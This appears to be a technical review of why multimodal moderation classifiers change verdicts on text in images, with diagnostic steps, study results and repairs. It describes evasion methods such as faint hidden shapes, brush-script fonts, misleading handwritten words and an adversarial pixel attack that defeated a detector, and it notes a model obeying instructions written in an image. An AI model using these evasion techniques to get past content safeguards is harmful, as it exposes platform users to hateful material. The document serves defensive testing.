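To train a model to read the original image without a shrunken copy, Peng and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that learned. The student received only the original image and wrote its own transcription. The teacher also received a shrunken copy and the correct text. At each step of the transcription, training moved the student's probabilities for the next piece of text towards the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct text alone because they also show which other characters look plausible.

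The trained model scored 88.6 on the original images, compared with 72.5 for ordinary training on the correct transcriptions. Giving the teacher both the shrunken copy and the correct text mattered, since the student scored 54.7 when the teacher had only the copy and 41.8 when it had only the text. Adjusting the image encoder alone brought the score to 71.1, while adjusting the language part alone left it at 29.3. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing how the model encodes the picture.

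The training reduced performance on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After the teacher method | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squint text | 26.5 | 88.6 | 72.5 |
| Questions about diagrams (AI2D) | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 95.9 | 93.0 | 64.7 |
| General text reading (OCRBench, out of 1,000) | 879 | 833 | 722 |

With the three-point fall on documents, the model lost seven points after training, up from about four before, which a platform that moderates many scanned pages might not accept. All the squint-text images contain text, so the score of 88.6 doesn't measure how often the trained model invents text in an ordinary photograph.

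The method isn't reliable for every model. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B's only from 6.9 to 12.5. Ordinary training raised Ministral's score to 48.1. Ministral was a poor teacher, and in one case it described a book and listed authors even though its prompt contained the correct answer, a person's name.

### Searching over several views

Different hidden messages become clear under different treatments. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) describes Adaptive View Retrieval, a system that produces seven views of each image: the original, one with more contrast, one that emphasises edges, three that separate foreground from background, and one that keeps only coarse shapes. It makes the same views of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols. The system learns which views to rely on for each image, finds the closest match in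 the library, and separately classifies the image as harmful or not.

The researchers tested it on the Hate in Plain Sight images and on similar pictures that contained harmless digits. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful images flagged and the share of harmless images allowed. A system that flags everything therefore scores 50%.

Adaptive View Retrieval scored 93.2%. On a harder set of the faint hateful messages and all the digits, it scored 92.6%. It correctly allowed 90.6% of the digits and caught 98.9% of the faint slurs and 90.3% of the faint symbols. A similar system trained on the original view alone scored 79.5%, and fixed filters without training scored at most about 60%. Some of those filters revealed more hateful messages but also raised more false alarms, a risk that Qu and colleagues did not measure in their blurring experiment.

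The system made 58 errors on 1,170 test images, missing 41 hateful images and wrongly flagging 17 harmless ones that contained digits. Most of the misses were symbols, especially faint ones. It mistook one faint symbol for a digit and allowed the picture. The published rates imply that only about 180 of the test images were harmless, all containing digits. The results are therefore little evidence of how the system treats ordinary photographs with nothing hidden in them.

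The system is also limited by its library. An operator can add a new slur or symbol without retraining the whole system, but it isn't designed to find messages that aren't in the library, and it performed worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

Chen and Soydaner also showed the seven views to a small multimodal model and asked it to name the hidden content in Li and colleagues' 112 pictures. They report 98.2% accuracy, but they counted a picture as correct if any of the seven answers was right, and an operator who doesn't know the content can't tell which answer that is. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this scoring with taking the most common answer. They used a new collection of hidden shapes and their own version of the seven views without the library. At least one answer was right for 45.1% of the pictures, but the most common answer was right for 19.4%.

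### When hidden messages are rare

ControlTrace uses a small neural network to reconstruct the hidden pattern as a plain greyscale picture, and a multimodal model then names the shape in it. It identified 60.2% of the hidden shapes, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method in the test. It identified 45.4% of the faintest shapes.

Ordinary compression, noise and downsampling changed the detector's accuracy on the faint shapes by no more than two points. An adversary with full access to the network reduced its accuracy on a sample of faint shapes from 43.3% to 9.0% by making small pixel changes calculated to disrupt the reconstruction. The same changes reduced the best earlier method's accuracy only from 15.3% to 11.0%, so an attack designed for one detector needn't work equally well on another. The researchers didn't test whether people could still recognise the shapes in the altered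 pictures.

Every picture in those tests contained something to find. Liu and colleagues ran another test in which the model could answer "none". The model reported hidden content in 61.5% of pictures with faint hidden shapes, but named the right shape in only 36.3%. It also reported hidden content in 5.28% of 10,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers warn that their experiments don't establish the model's precision (the share of its reports that are correct) when pictures with hidden content are as common as they are in actual use.

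If π is the share of uploads with hidden content, r the share of those that the detector reports, and q the share of ordinary uploads that it reports by mistake, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads and one in 10,000, or 100, contains a hidden shape. If the detector performs as it did in the test, it would report about 62 of them, along with 5.28% of the other 999,900, or about 52,800 false reports. Only about one report in 860 would be correct. Even if 1% of uploads had hidden content, about nine in ten reports would be false. Half the reports would be correct only if about 8% of uploads had hidden content.

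An operator can discard reports of things its policy doesn't forbid, such as a cat or a tree, and this might remove most of the false reports. Suppose one false report in 100 names something forbidden, and all 100 hidden shapes are forbidden. That leaves about 528 false reports and 36 that name the right shape, so about one report in 16 is correct. That may be manageable if a person checks each report, but not if the software removes posts automatically.

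If one upload in 10,000 contains a hidden shape, at least half of the original reports will be correct only if the detector raises a false report on no more than about one ordinary upload in 16,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 49,000 ordinary photographs and get no false reports. Liu and colleagues' 10,000 photographs produced 528 false reports.

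## Finding out why a verdict changed

When a classifier flags "The picnic starts at noon" in one font and allows it in another, it may have misread a word, or it may have read every word correctly both times and still given a different verdict. The fix depends on which happened, since better OCR won't help a classifier that already reads the text correctly. A tester can often find out by giving the classifier the same content in stages.

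### Five steps

The steps below apply when the classifier flags a prohibited item in one rendering and allows it in another. The tester should first resubmit both files several times, because if the same file gets different verdicts, the rendering need not be the cause of the change.

1. **Inspect the image after preprocessing.** Shrink and recompress the file as the service does, and ask someone who hasn't seen the original to read the result.
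2. **Ask for a transcription.** Have the classifier copy out the words exactly and, in a separate request, describe the picture. Leave the policy out of both requests.
3. **Judge the transcription as plain text.** Start a new conversation, so that the image is no longer available, and apply the policy to the transcript. Do the same with the correct text.
4. **Judge the image again with the correct text supplied.**
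5. **Vary one visual factor at a time.** Start from the rendering that failed and undo its changes singly, then apply each change singly to the seed item.

The number of steps a tester can carry out depends on the classifier's design. If the system runs OCR and then a text classifier, the tester can read the extracted string directly. A single-task image classifier can't transcribe anything, so only the first and last steps are possible. A service that returns only scores can't provide a transcription either, but if it accepts text, the tester can still submit the correct words.

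Transcripts need checking by hand. *Reading, Not Thinking* asked two models to copy out handwritten exam questions, and 15 of the 300 replies followed an instruction written in the image instead. A model may also refuse to copy abusive text, and a refusal is not a reading error.

The third step removes the image as well as the need to read it, and the presence of an image can itself change a model's behaviour. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that one small model refused 85.6% of harmful typed requests sent without an image, but 88% to 99% when any image was attached, even a blank one. Submitting the transcript with and without a blank image tests whether the presence of an image affects the verdict.

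In the fourth step, the model may base its verdict on the supplied text alone. Lu and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made better moderation decisions from text alone than from text and image together. So a correct verdict at this step doesn't prove that the model interpreted the image correctly.

The table gives the likely cause for common patterns of results.

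| Shrunken image | Transcript | Verdict on transcript | Verdict on image with correct text | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible | Wrong | Allowed | Flagged | Resizing or compression destroyed the words |
| Legible | Wrong | Allowed | Flagged | The classifier misread the words |
| Legible | Correct | Flagged | Flagged | The classifier can read the words but doesn't use them properly when judging the image |
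| Legible | Correct | Flagged | Allowed | The picture or the styling outweighs the words |
| Legible | Correct | Allowed | Allowed | The words alone don't trigger the policy; check what the picture contributed to the original flag |
| Legible | Correct, but the picture is described wrongly | Either | Either | The classifier failed to recognise the picture, or writing in it overrode what it shows |

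### A worked case

Suppose a multimodal model enforces the imaginary policy against picnics. It flags the announcement in a plain font but usually allows it in grey brush script, even though all five readers can read the shrunken copy. The tester submits each version 20 times.

| Submission | Flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Plain black font | 20 |
| Grey brush script | 3 |
| The model's transcripts of the brush script, as text | 19 |
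| The same transcripts with a blank image | 19 |
| Grey brush script with the correct text supplied | 20 |
| Black brush script | 4 |
| Grey plain font | 20 |
| Grey brush script, with a request to copy out the words before judging | 18 |

One transcript read "The panic starts at noon", and the model correctly allowed it. Misreading might therefore explain about one miss in 20, but the model missed 17. It can read the brush script when asked and flags the words when given them as text, which matches the third row of the diagnostic table. The font triggers the fault, and the colour has little effect. If the tester had stopped after finding that brush script causes flips, they would probably have concluded that the model can't read it.

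### Models that read correctly and still answer wrongly

*Reading, Not Thinking* found this pattern in real models. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and six downloadable models on seven benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school science, graduate science, arithmetic word problems, programming, scientific papers and Wikipedia passages. They presented the questions in five ways:

- as typed text
- as an image containing both the question and the instructions
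- as an image with typed instructions
- as an image, with a request to transcribe it and then answer in the same reply
- as an image to transcribe, followed by a new request to answer the transcript.

The last method combines the second and third diagnostic steps. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems that four of the models solved.

| Model | Typed text | Image | Transcribe and answer in one reply | Own transcript as new text |
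|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B solved fewer than a third of the problems from images but nearly all of them from its own transcripts, so it could read the images. Its answers from images averaged 32 characters instead of 617. The researchers found that most models' replies were between 8.6 and 85 times shorter when the input was an image, and they conclude that image input makes models less likely to work through a problem.

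Two further experiments support this for Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding "Please think step-by-step" to the image raised its score from 30.7% to 87.0%, although the two runs also differed in some rendering and output settings. Training it to respond to the image with the reasoning it had produced for the typed text raised the score to 92.7%.

The explanation doesn't fit every model. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more for images than for typed problems (142 words against 131), yet it scored 35 points lower on images. The training experiment also doesn't fully rule out a visual cause, because retraining only Qwen3-VL-8B's image encoder raised its score to 85.3%. The researchers acknowledge that several mechanisms may be involved. They also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type and found that calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text. The difference was no longer significant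 when they compared the same models on the same benchmarks.

GPT-5.2 had no difficulty with the images, but its score fell by 28 points when it worked from its own transcripts. A tester who ran the diagnosis only on the model's failures might have blamed how it read the images, even though working from a transcript was itself causing errors. The same steps are therefore worth running on some renderings whose verdict did not change.

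### Fonts and a conflict between studies

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, changing the font alone changed accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points. Handwriting caused the largest losses and was the only alternative style that lowered accuracy on average. Inverting the colours changed accuracy significantly in 12 of 20 comparisons, but did not consistently lower it.

Few of the losses on handwriting seem to come from misreading. In the transcription check, the two models got between 0.9% and 6.1% of words wrong, and they were not significantly more likely to answer a question wrong when they misread more of its words. The check used only 50 questions for each model and benchmark, and it can't rule out errors caused by misreading a single crucial word, such as missing a "not".

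Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) found in *Same Content, Different Answers* that font had almost no effect on accuracy. They rendered 1,085 general-knowledge questions in three fonts, one of them cursive, and at three resolutions, and added a coloured version of each. For most of their 15 models, accuracy differed by no more than two points between fonts.

*Reading, Not Thinking* attributes the conflict to its focus on accuracy, where van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues also used accuracy to compare fonts. Other differences seem more likely to matter. Van Sprang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, which would help a model that otherwise answers too briefly. They also kept only the questions that a model had transcribed perfectly, which removes any failure caused by misreading. Their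 cursive font may have been easier than the other study's handwriting font, and general-knowledge questions need less working out than arithmetic. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Answers can also change while accuracy stays the same. Even on questions it had transcribed perfectly, the most consistent model gave the same answer to the typed question and all its images only 72.1% of the time. The remaining 27.9% is closer to a worst-case flip rate than to an average, and some of the changes may be noise. Resolution, unlike font, clearly affected reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images perfectly at 200 DPI but only 57.4% at 50 DPI, although the researchers had checked that people could read the smaller text.

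In VISTA-Bench, Liu and colleagues emphasize reading errors more. They gave over 30 models 1,500 questions, each as typed text and as an image. The images lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 11.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 1.6. The loss also depended on how the text was rendered. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with brush script, but almost none with larger type or ordinary fonts.

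They also transcribed the images with separate OCR programs, then gave the transcripts to two of the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Image | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Transcript by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Transcript by Tesseract | 33.2 | 35.4 |

The better OCR program recovered about half of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss and three quarters of InternVL3.5-8B's. The remaining loss could come from how the models handle the questions or from errors in the transcripts. Tesseract's transcripts were worse than no transcription, so using them in the third step would test Tesseract rather than the model. The third step should use the classifier's own transcript, with the correct text for comparison.

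### Real documents and artificial renderings

The models in *Reading, Not Thinking* often had less trouble with real documents than with text the researchers drew on a blank canvas. On questions about scientific papers, most did better with images of the original PDF pages than with typed text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 52% to 77%. The researchers suggest this is because training data contains many real PDFs and few artificial renderings.

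Their appendix gives reason to doubt that appearance explains most of this. It reports results for the same papers redrawn as plain text images, using a larger set of questions. GPT-5.2 scored 55% with typed text, 72% with the redrawn pages and 75% with the originals, so most of the improvement did not depend on the pages looking real. Two of the other three models tested this way showed a similar pattern.

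The Wikipedia results suggest the opposite. Average accuracy across seven models was 6.4 points lower with screenshots of the real pages than with typed text, but 5.1 points higher with artificial images of the same passages. This comparison used only 100 questions, and some screenshots differed from the original passages.

The type of question probably matters too. The largest losses were on word problems, which take more calculation than finding a fact in a document. Artificial renderings may exaggerate or understate a moderation team's flip rate. The team can check by redrawing the text of a few hundred real screenshots and comparing the verdicts on the originals and the redrawn versions.

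### Colour on individual words

Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative is closer to moderation than arithmetic is. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* describes a test with 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as one calling a system excellent but its design terrible. The researchers recoloured either the positive or the negative words, using six colours at three strengths, and left everything else black. They scored positive verdicts as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1.

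Colouring positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42, and colouring negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. No colour moved the average of either LLaVA model by more than 0.06. These figures are the largest shifts among 36 colour conditions, so a typical colour had less effect. The four models tested are fairly old, and all the sentences were in English.

The effect of colour depended on the layout of the text. In longer passages with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B's verdict always matched the second half, whatever the colours. A tester who tried only those passages would have concluded that the model ignores colour.

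Fading the text caused a different problem. The researchers asked the models questions about a passage with one misleading word in black and the rest in grey. As the grey became paler, the share of IDEFICS2-8B's answers that repeated the misleading word rose from 24% to 36%, while Qwen2-VL-7B's share rose only from 4% to 6%. IDEFICS2-8B answered very few questions correctly in any condition, so it may have been picking out the few words it could read.

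In a separate check with single words, reading accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and that range varied with the model and font size. Testers who vary contrast therefore need to use closely spaced levels, or they may miss the point where reading fails.

### When writing overrides the picture

A classifier can read a word correctly and then mistake it for what the picture shows. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (*SCAM*, 2025) measured this with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A clock, for example, might have a note reading "taxi". They made two more versions of each photograph, one with the note blanked out and one with the word typed on it. The models had to choose whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note.

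The researchers tested 99 image encoders that match pictures to text labels. Handwritten notes lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed ones by 36. Multimodal models varied widely:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |

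Both LLaVA models use the same image encoder, which chose the correct object in only 33.9% of the handwritten versions when tested alone. The larger language model seems to compensate for much of the encoder's weakness. But the question offered the misleading word as one of only two answers, and a model asked to describe the picture freely might make the mistake less often.

The three matched versions help with diagnosis because only the writing changes. Under the picnic policy, a tester could photograph a picnic with a blank sign, a sign with an unrelated word and a sign reading "library". If the classifier flags the first two pictures and allows the third, the word is overriding the scene. If it also allows the picture with the blank sign, the sign may be covering something important. This test suits rules about what a picture depicts, but not rules about memes, where the words are supposed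 to affect the verdict.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the problem inside the image encoder CLIP. CLIP builds a summary of the image over many layers, and components called attention heads determine which parts of the image contribute to it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the written word from the summary at each layer. Information about the object accumulated gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, just after a few heads that draw mainly on areas containing text.

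To test whether those heads cause the error, the researchers varied how strongly the heads drew on the image. The more the heads drew on the image, the more the written word influenced the answer. Switching off selected heads, at most about a tenth of the total, improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 points across five sizes of CLIP. Accuracy on the same kinds of photographs without added words changed by less than one point.

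One of these heads also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs. A watermark may therefore affect a CLIP-based classifier's verdict even if the watermark's text is unrelated to the policy. The finding may not apply to multimodal models such as LLaVA, which also use information from individual patches, because the word can reach the language model through those patches.

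### From exam questions to moderation

The diagnostic steps also apply to moderation because they rely on comparing inputs, regardless of the question's subject. The percentages don't, because an exam question requires a particular answer out of several possible ones, while a moderation verdict depends on a policy and often on a threshold.

The closest safety evidence is about refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compared how ten models responded to harmful requests as typed text and as images of text. Refusal rates for the images were 10% to 60% in one set-up and 61% to 100% with a neutral prompt. Five of the models refused more than 90% of directly harmful typed requests, whatever image came with them. Refusal rates can therefore depend heavily on both the model and the wording around an image, but refusing a request is a different task from applying a platform's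 policy to a post.

Moderation models also fail on pictures for reasons unrelated to fonts or colours. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard3-Vision, judging images without accompanying text, reached an F1 score of 0.83 on pornography but only 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. Hateful memes, which can't be judged from a correct transcript alone, were the hardest category in the same tests, with no model scoring above 0.87.

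None of these studies tested whether image input makes a moderation model reason less about a policy. Any effect may be small for an obvious slur, which takes little reasoning to identify. It could be larger for a quotation that the policy permits only when the poster condemns it, because the model has to read the words, find the condemnation and apply the exception. If so, verdicts should flip more often on items that depend on exceptions, even when the transcripts are correct. Services that return only scores don't give testers any reasoning to measure, so a change in their verdicts would need another explanation.

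## Making the verdict more stable, and what it costs

In the worked case above, the model caught most of the brush-script announcements once the prompt included an instruction to copy out the words before judging. That one-line change may be enough to fix this fault. But nobody has yet checked how the new prompt affects verdicts on harmless posts or other fonts, and changes that catch more violations often flag more permitted pictures too. The choice of fix should be based on what caused the wrong verdicts.

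| Cause of the changed verdict | Repair to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the words but doesn't use them, or the service checks the rule only in text | Extract the text and judge it separately | The text check ignores the picture |
| Resizing destroys small print | Send a larger image, or overlapping sections of it | More computation |
| Different items fail in different renderings | Judge several views of each upload | One query per view, and more false alarms under some rules |
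| One common style fails for most items | Train on that style | False alarms, and losses on other tasks |
| People repost an image that reviewers have already judged | Match it by perceptual hash | Wrong matches, which multiply as the bank grows |
| The right verdict depends on context, or the views disagree | Send the item to a person | Reviewers' time |

### Judging the words on their own

The operator transcribes the image with OCR software or the model itself, then submits the transcript to a text classifier as a new request. The system flags the item if either the picture or the text breaks the policy. This lets a service such as omni-moderation, which checks for harassment only in text, check the words in an image too. It can also help a model that reads text in images accurately but classifies it poorly, though GPT-5.2's results in the arithmetic tests showed that it doesn't suit every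 model.

Asking for a transcript and a verdict in the same reply may not be enough. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested fixes on 1,700 pictures containing harmful text that moderation models tend to miss. The standard prompt already told Qwen3-VL-235B to transcribe the text before judging it. The model allowed 90.4% of the pictures, although the harmful text was counted as extracted in 31.1% of all the pictures. By that measure, the model transcribed the text in at least 21.5% of the pictures and still allowed them. The true figure may be lower, because text counted as extracted if all its characters appeared anywhere in the reply.

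The researchers then tried a longer prompt that told the model to inspect the picture and work out its meaning step by step. The miss rate fell only to 83.2%, while the share of harmless web images that the model flagged rose from 1.5% to 4.2%, an extra 27,000 wrong flags per million harmless images.

A separate text check can't catch the skunk meme, because its caption is harmless without the photograph. It may also flag a news picture for the words on a protester's banner. If the picture check and the text check each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images, together they wrongly flag up to 2%.

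### Judging several views

Another fix is to classify several copies of each upload, such as the original, a greyscale copy and a slightly smaller one, and combine the verdicts. The rule for combining them matters a lot. Suppose that, on each of five copies, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless images and misses 20% of prohibited ones, and that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong flags per million harmless images | Misses per 1,000 prohibited images |
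|---|---|---|
| Use one view | 10,000 | 200 |
| Flag if any of the five views is flagged | 49,000 | fewer than 1 |
| Flag if at least three of the five are flagged | about 10 | 58 |

The second row follows from 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. Real views of one picture share most of their errors, so the benefits and the extra false alarms will both be smaller. If the five views always agree, all three rules give the result in the first row, and the operator pays for five queries instead of one.

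To compare the rules fairly, the operator should set each rule's threshold so that they all produce the same number of false alarms. If errors are independent across views, the "any of five" rule keeps its false-alarm rate at 1% only if each view wrongly flags no more than 0.2% of harmless images, and a threshold that strict will miss more violations. Majority voting can also make a weak classifier worse. If the classifier flags a prohibited item in 40% of possible views, a vote of five random views flags it only 32% of the time.

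The best evidence comes from charts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, had software draw the same data in eight styles and asked three small multimodal models a question about each chart. Because they controlled the data, they knew the right answer and knew that restyling hadn't changed it. Pooling the eight answers raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.1%, whereas pooling eight answers about one unaltered image left it at 64.4%.

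Which views were used mattered more than how varied they were. Switching between two plotting programs caused more than twice as much disagreement as any other change, and 11 of the 14 style factors had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from noise. A moderation team should likewise pick the views that flip verdicts on its own system, but use only "must stay" changes, which should leave the verdict the same. A crop that removes a heading condemning the content would trigger the "any of five" rule because it changed the image's meaning, not just its appearance.

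Yes-or-no answers are closer to moderation verdicts. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on such questions rose from 78.83% to 79.57% with two generated views added to the original, and to 81.13% with four. Developers with access to the model's probabilities can pool the views earlier, as the model generates its answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that averages the probabilities for each next piece of text across all the views to produce a single answer.

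### Disagreement as a warning

An operator can also treat disagreement between the verdicts on different versions of an image as a sign that a verdict may be wrong. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, made five altered copies of each photograph: one mirrored, one blurred, one in greyscale, one with more contrast and one with adjusted brightness. A small second network used the classifier's scores for all six versions to predict whether the classifier's answer on the original was wrong.

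They measured how often the warning was stronger for a random wrong answer than for a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a collection of object photographs, the network scored 0.846, compared with 0.807 for a warning based on the classifier's highest score alone. When the network was given only the scores for the original photograph, it reached 0.813, so most of the improvement came from the altered copies. The gain was smaller for a stronger classifier on ImageNet, from 0.866 to 0.875.

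Agreement between chart styles was also a good sign of a correct answer, scoring between 0.86 and 0.91 on the same scale. But Khanbayov and Kurban show mathematically why this may not carry over to moderation. A model can misread a chart in many ways, so its wrong answers tend to differ. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of a model's errors on a question, then any answer that makes up more than 1/L of its answers across all possible styles must be right. When a verdict can only be "allowed" or "flagged", there is just one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

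In a second paper, *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) looked for errors that stay the same in every style. Suppose a bar represents 10 and a model always adds 3 to what it reads, so its output is 13 in every style. If the tester doubles the data, the output should double to 26, but it is 23, which exposes the error. A model that multiplies every reading by 1.5 passes this test, because its output doubles from 15 to 30. Adding 5 to the data exposes that model, because its output should rise from 15 to 20 but rises to 22.5.

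In general, an edit φ cannot expose an error e if

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

where a is the true answer. In other words, misreading the edited chart gives the same result as applying the edit to the misread answer. The researchers prove that one multiplication and one addition together expose every error that consists of multiplying by a constant and adding a constant. Changing the style never exposes such an error, because the expected answer stays the same.

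Among 900 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 wrong answers on which at least three quarters of the styles agreed. A warning based on edits caught 53.6% of them, but it also flagged 14% of correct answers. For 28.9% of the 97 wrong answers, no edit gave any sign of the error.

The proofs concern chart readings, but in moderation, too, verdicts can agree across views and still be wrong. If a classifier ignores the stamp "CANCELLED" in every font, its verdicts on a notice for a cancelled picnic will agree despite the error. Only a must-change test, which makes an edit that should change the verdict, exposes this fault. The test works best before release, because an operator would need to know what a live upload means before making such an edit.

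### Sending disagreements to people

When the views disagree, the operator can send the item to a person. Alecci and colleagues recommend this for uncertain or high-risk cases, and note that evasion takes almost no resources while every extra check uses more of the defender's. They don't measure the cost of review, but the time it takes can be roughly estimated. If five independent views each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images, about 49,000 of every million harmless images would produce a split verdict. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 408 hours, or roughly a 40-hour week for ten people.

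Engineers call this trade-off *selective prediction*, in which the system decides fewer cases by itself to make fewer errors on those it does decide. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) explains that this works only if the system becomes less confident as the evidence gets worse. In moderation, the verdicts should differ across views more often as pictures become harder to read. If a classifier allows every blurred picture in all five views, the pictures that most need a reviewer will never reach one. The operator should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of items that get the same verdict in every view.

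Reviewers need the accompanying post as well as the image if the policy has exceptions for reporting or condemnation.

### Training on varied renderings

If a classifier fails on most items shown in one ordinary style, the developer can add examples of that style to the training data. The OASIS paper reports that retraining a moderation model on its altered images made the model more robust. An early study of hateful memes found that the benefits can be uneven.

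*HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested three classifiers of the time on memes altered in nine simple ways, such as blurring the caption, adding specks or imitating newsprint. On average, the changes lowered F1 scores by about 1% to 2% on the Hateful Memes collection, 3% to 6% on misogynistic memes (MAMI), and 7% to 10% on memes about Covid-19 and US politics (HarMeme). The largest single drop was 28.2%, although the abstract gives it as about 10%. The paper doesn't report checking whether people could still read the altered memes, so some of the most heavily altered ones may have been hard for people to read too.

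The researchers then tried two kinds of training on one of the classifiers, UNITER. The first, *contrastive training*, teaches the model to represent a meme and its altered copy in similar ways. For meme i and its copy j, it minimises

ℓ(i, j) = −ln [exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)]

where s is the similarity between two internal representations, the sum runs over every item k in the batch except i itself, and the constant τ controls how strongly the training separates different memes. The penalty is small when a meme is much closer to its own copy than to the other items. The second kind, *adversarial training*, slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of either the picture or the words and trains the model to give the right label anyway. The researchers also averaged the outputs of the two resulting models.

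The table shows the average loss of F1 from the nine changes, in per cent, and how each method altered the score on the changed memes.

| Collection | Loss before the repair | Contrastive training | Adversarial training | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.82 | −0.06 | +2.27 | +2.52 |
| HarMeme | 9.94 | −1.37 | +0.48 | +0.85 |
| MAMI | 2.97 | −7.78 | −3.22 | −2.28 |

On Hateful Memes, the combined method raised performance by more than the changes had lowered it, so the training may have improved the classifier in general. On HarMeme, where the changes did the most damage, it recovered less than a tenth of the loss. The HarMeme test set contains only 354 memes, so a gain of that size could come from about three of them. All three methods made the results on MAMI worse, and the researchers suspect this is because its images are of poor quality. These classifiers are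 now obsolete, but developers still have to check whether training that works on one collection harms performance on another.

Li and colleagues also retrained a newer multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They combined their 1,700 harmful pictures with 1,700 harmless ones from the web, trained the model on half of each set and tested it on the rest.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
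| Harmful pictures missed | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Harmful pictures whose text the model extracted | 24.8% | 34.9% |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 1.6% | 8.2% |

After training, the model flagged far more of the harmful pictures but could read only slightly more of them. It flagged 86.5% and extracted the text from 34.9%, so it flagged at least 51.6% without extracting their text. The researchers infer that it had mostly learned what such pictures look like, which is plausible, though it may also have recognised some words that it didn't write out. Testing the model on harmless sentences in the same visual styles would help to settle the question. The researchers' harmless pictures were ordinary web images, so the false positive rate could be higher for harmless text in those styles.

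Even on ordinary images, an increase of 6.6 points means 66,000 more wrong flags per million. The test included only 850 harmless images, so the true increase could plausibly be between 46,000 and 86,000.

Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how common harmful pictures are. Suppose they make up one in 1,000 uploads. In a million uploads, the trained model would catch 815 more of them and wrongly flag about 66,000 more harmless images, or 81 for each extra catch. Step-by-step prompting would add fewer false alarms in total, but it would catch only 72 more harmful pictures, with about 375 wrong flags for each. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough.

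Training can also damage abilities that the false positive rate doesn't measure, as the squint-text training did with questions about documents.

### Penalising disagreement

A developer can also train for stability directly, by adding a penalty for different outputs on two renderings of the same item:

total loss = error on the label + λ × disagreement between renderings

The constant λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. A large λ can push a model towards a stable but useless verdict, such as allowing everything.

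Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, applied such a penalty while the model was in use, without labels. For each question, their method compares the model's outputs on several versions of the input, then adjusts the model in small steps, usually one to four, to bring the outputs closer to each other and to the most common answer.

On restyled photographs, this raised Qwen2-VL's consistency from 61.67% to 99.14% but its accuracy only from 21.13% to 22.58%. The model almost always gave the same answer across styles, but most of its answers were still wrong. Accuracy rose more on reworded questions, from 66.72% to 72.14%. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of most commercial services can't use it, and it adds training steps for every item the system judges.

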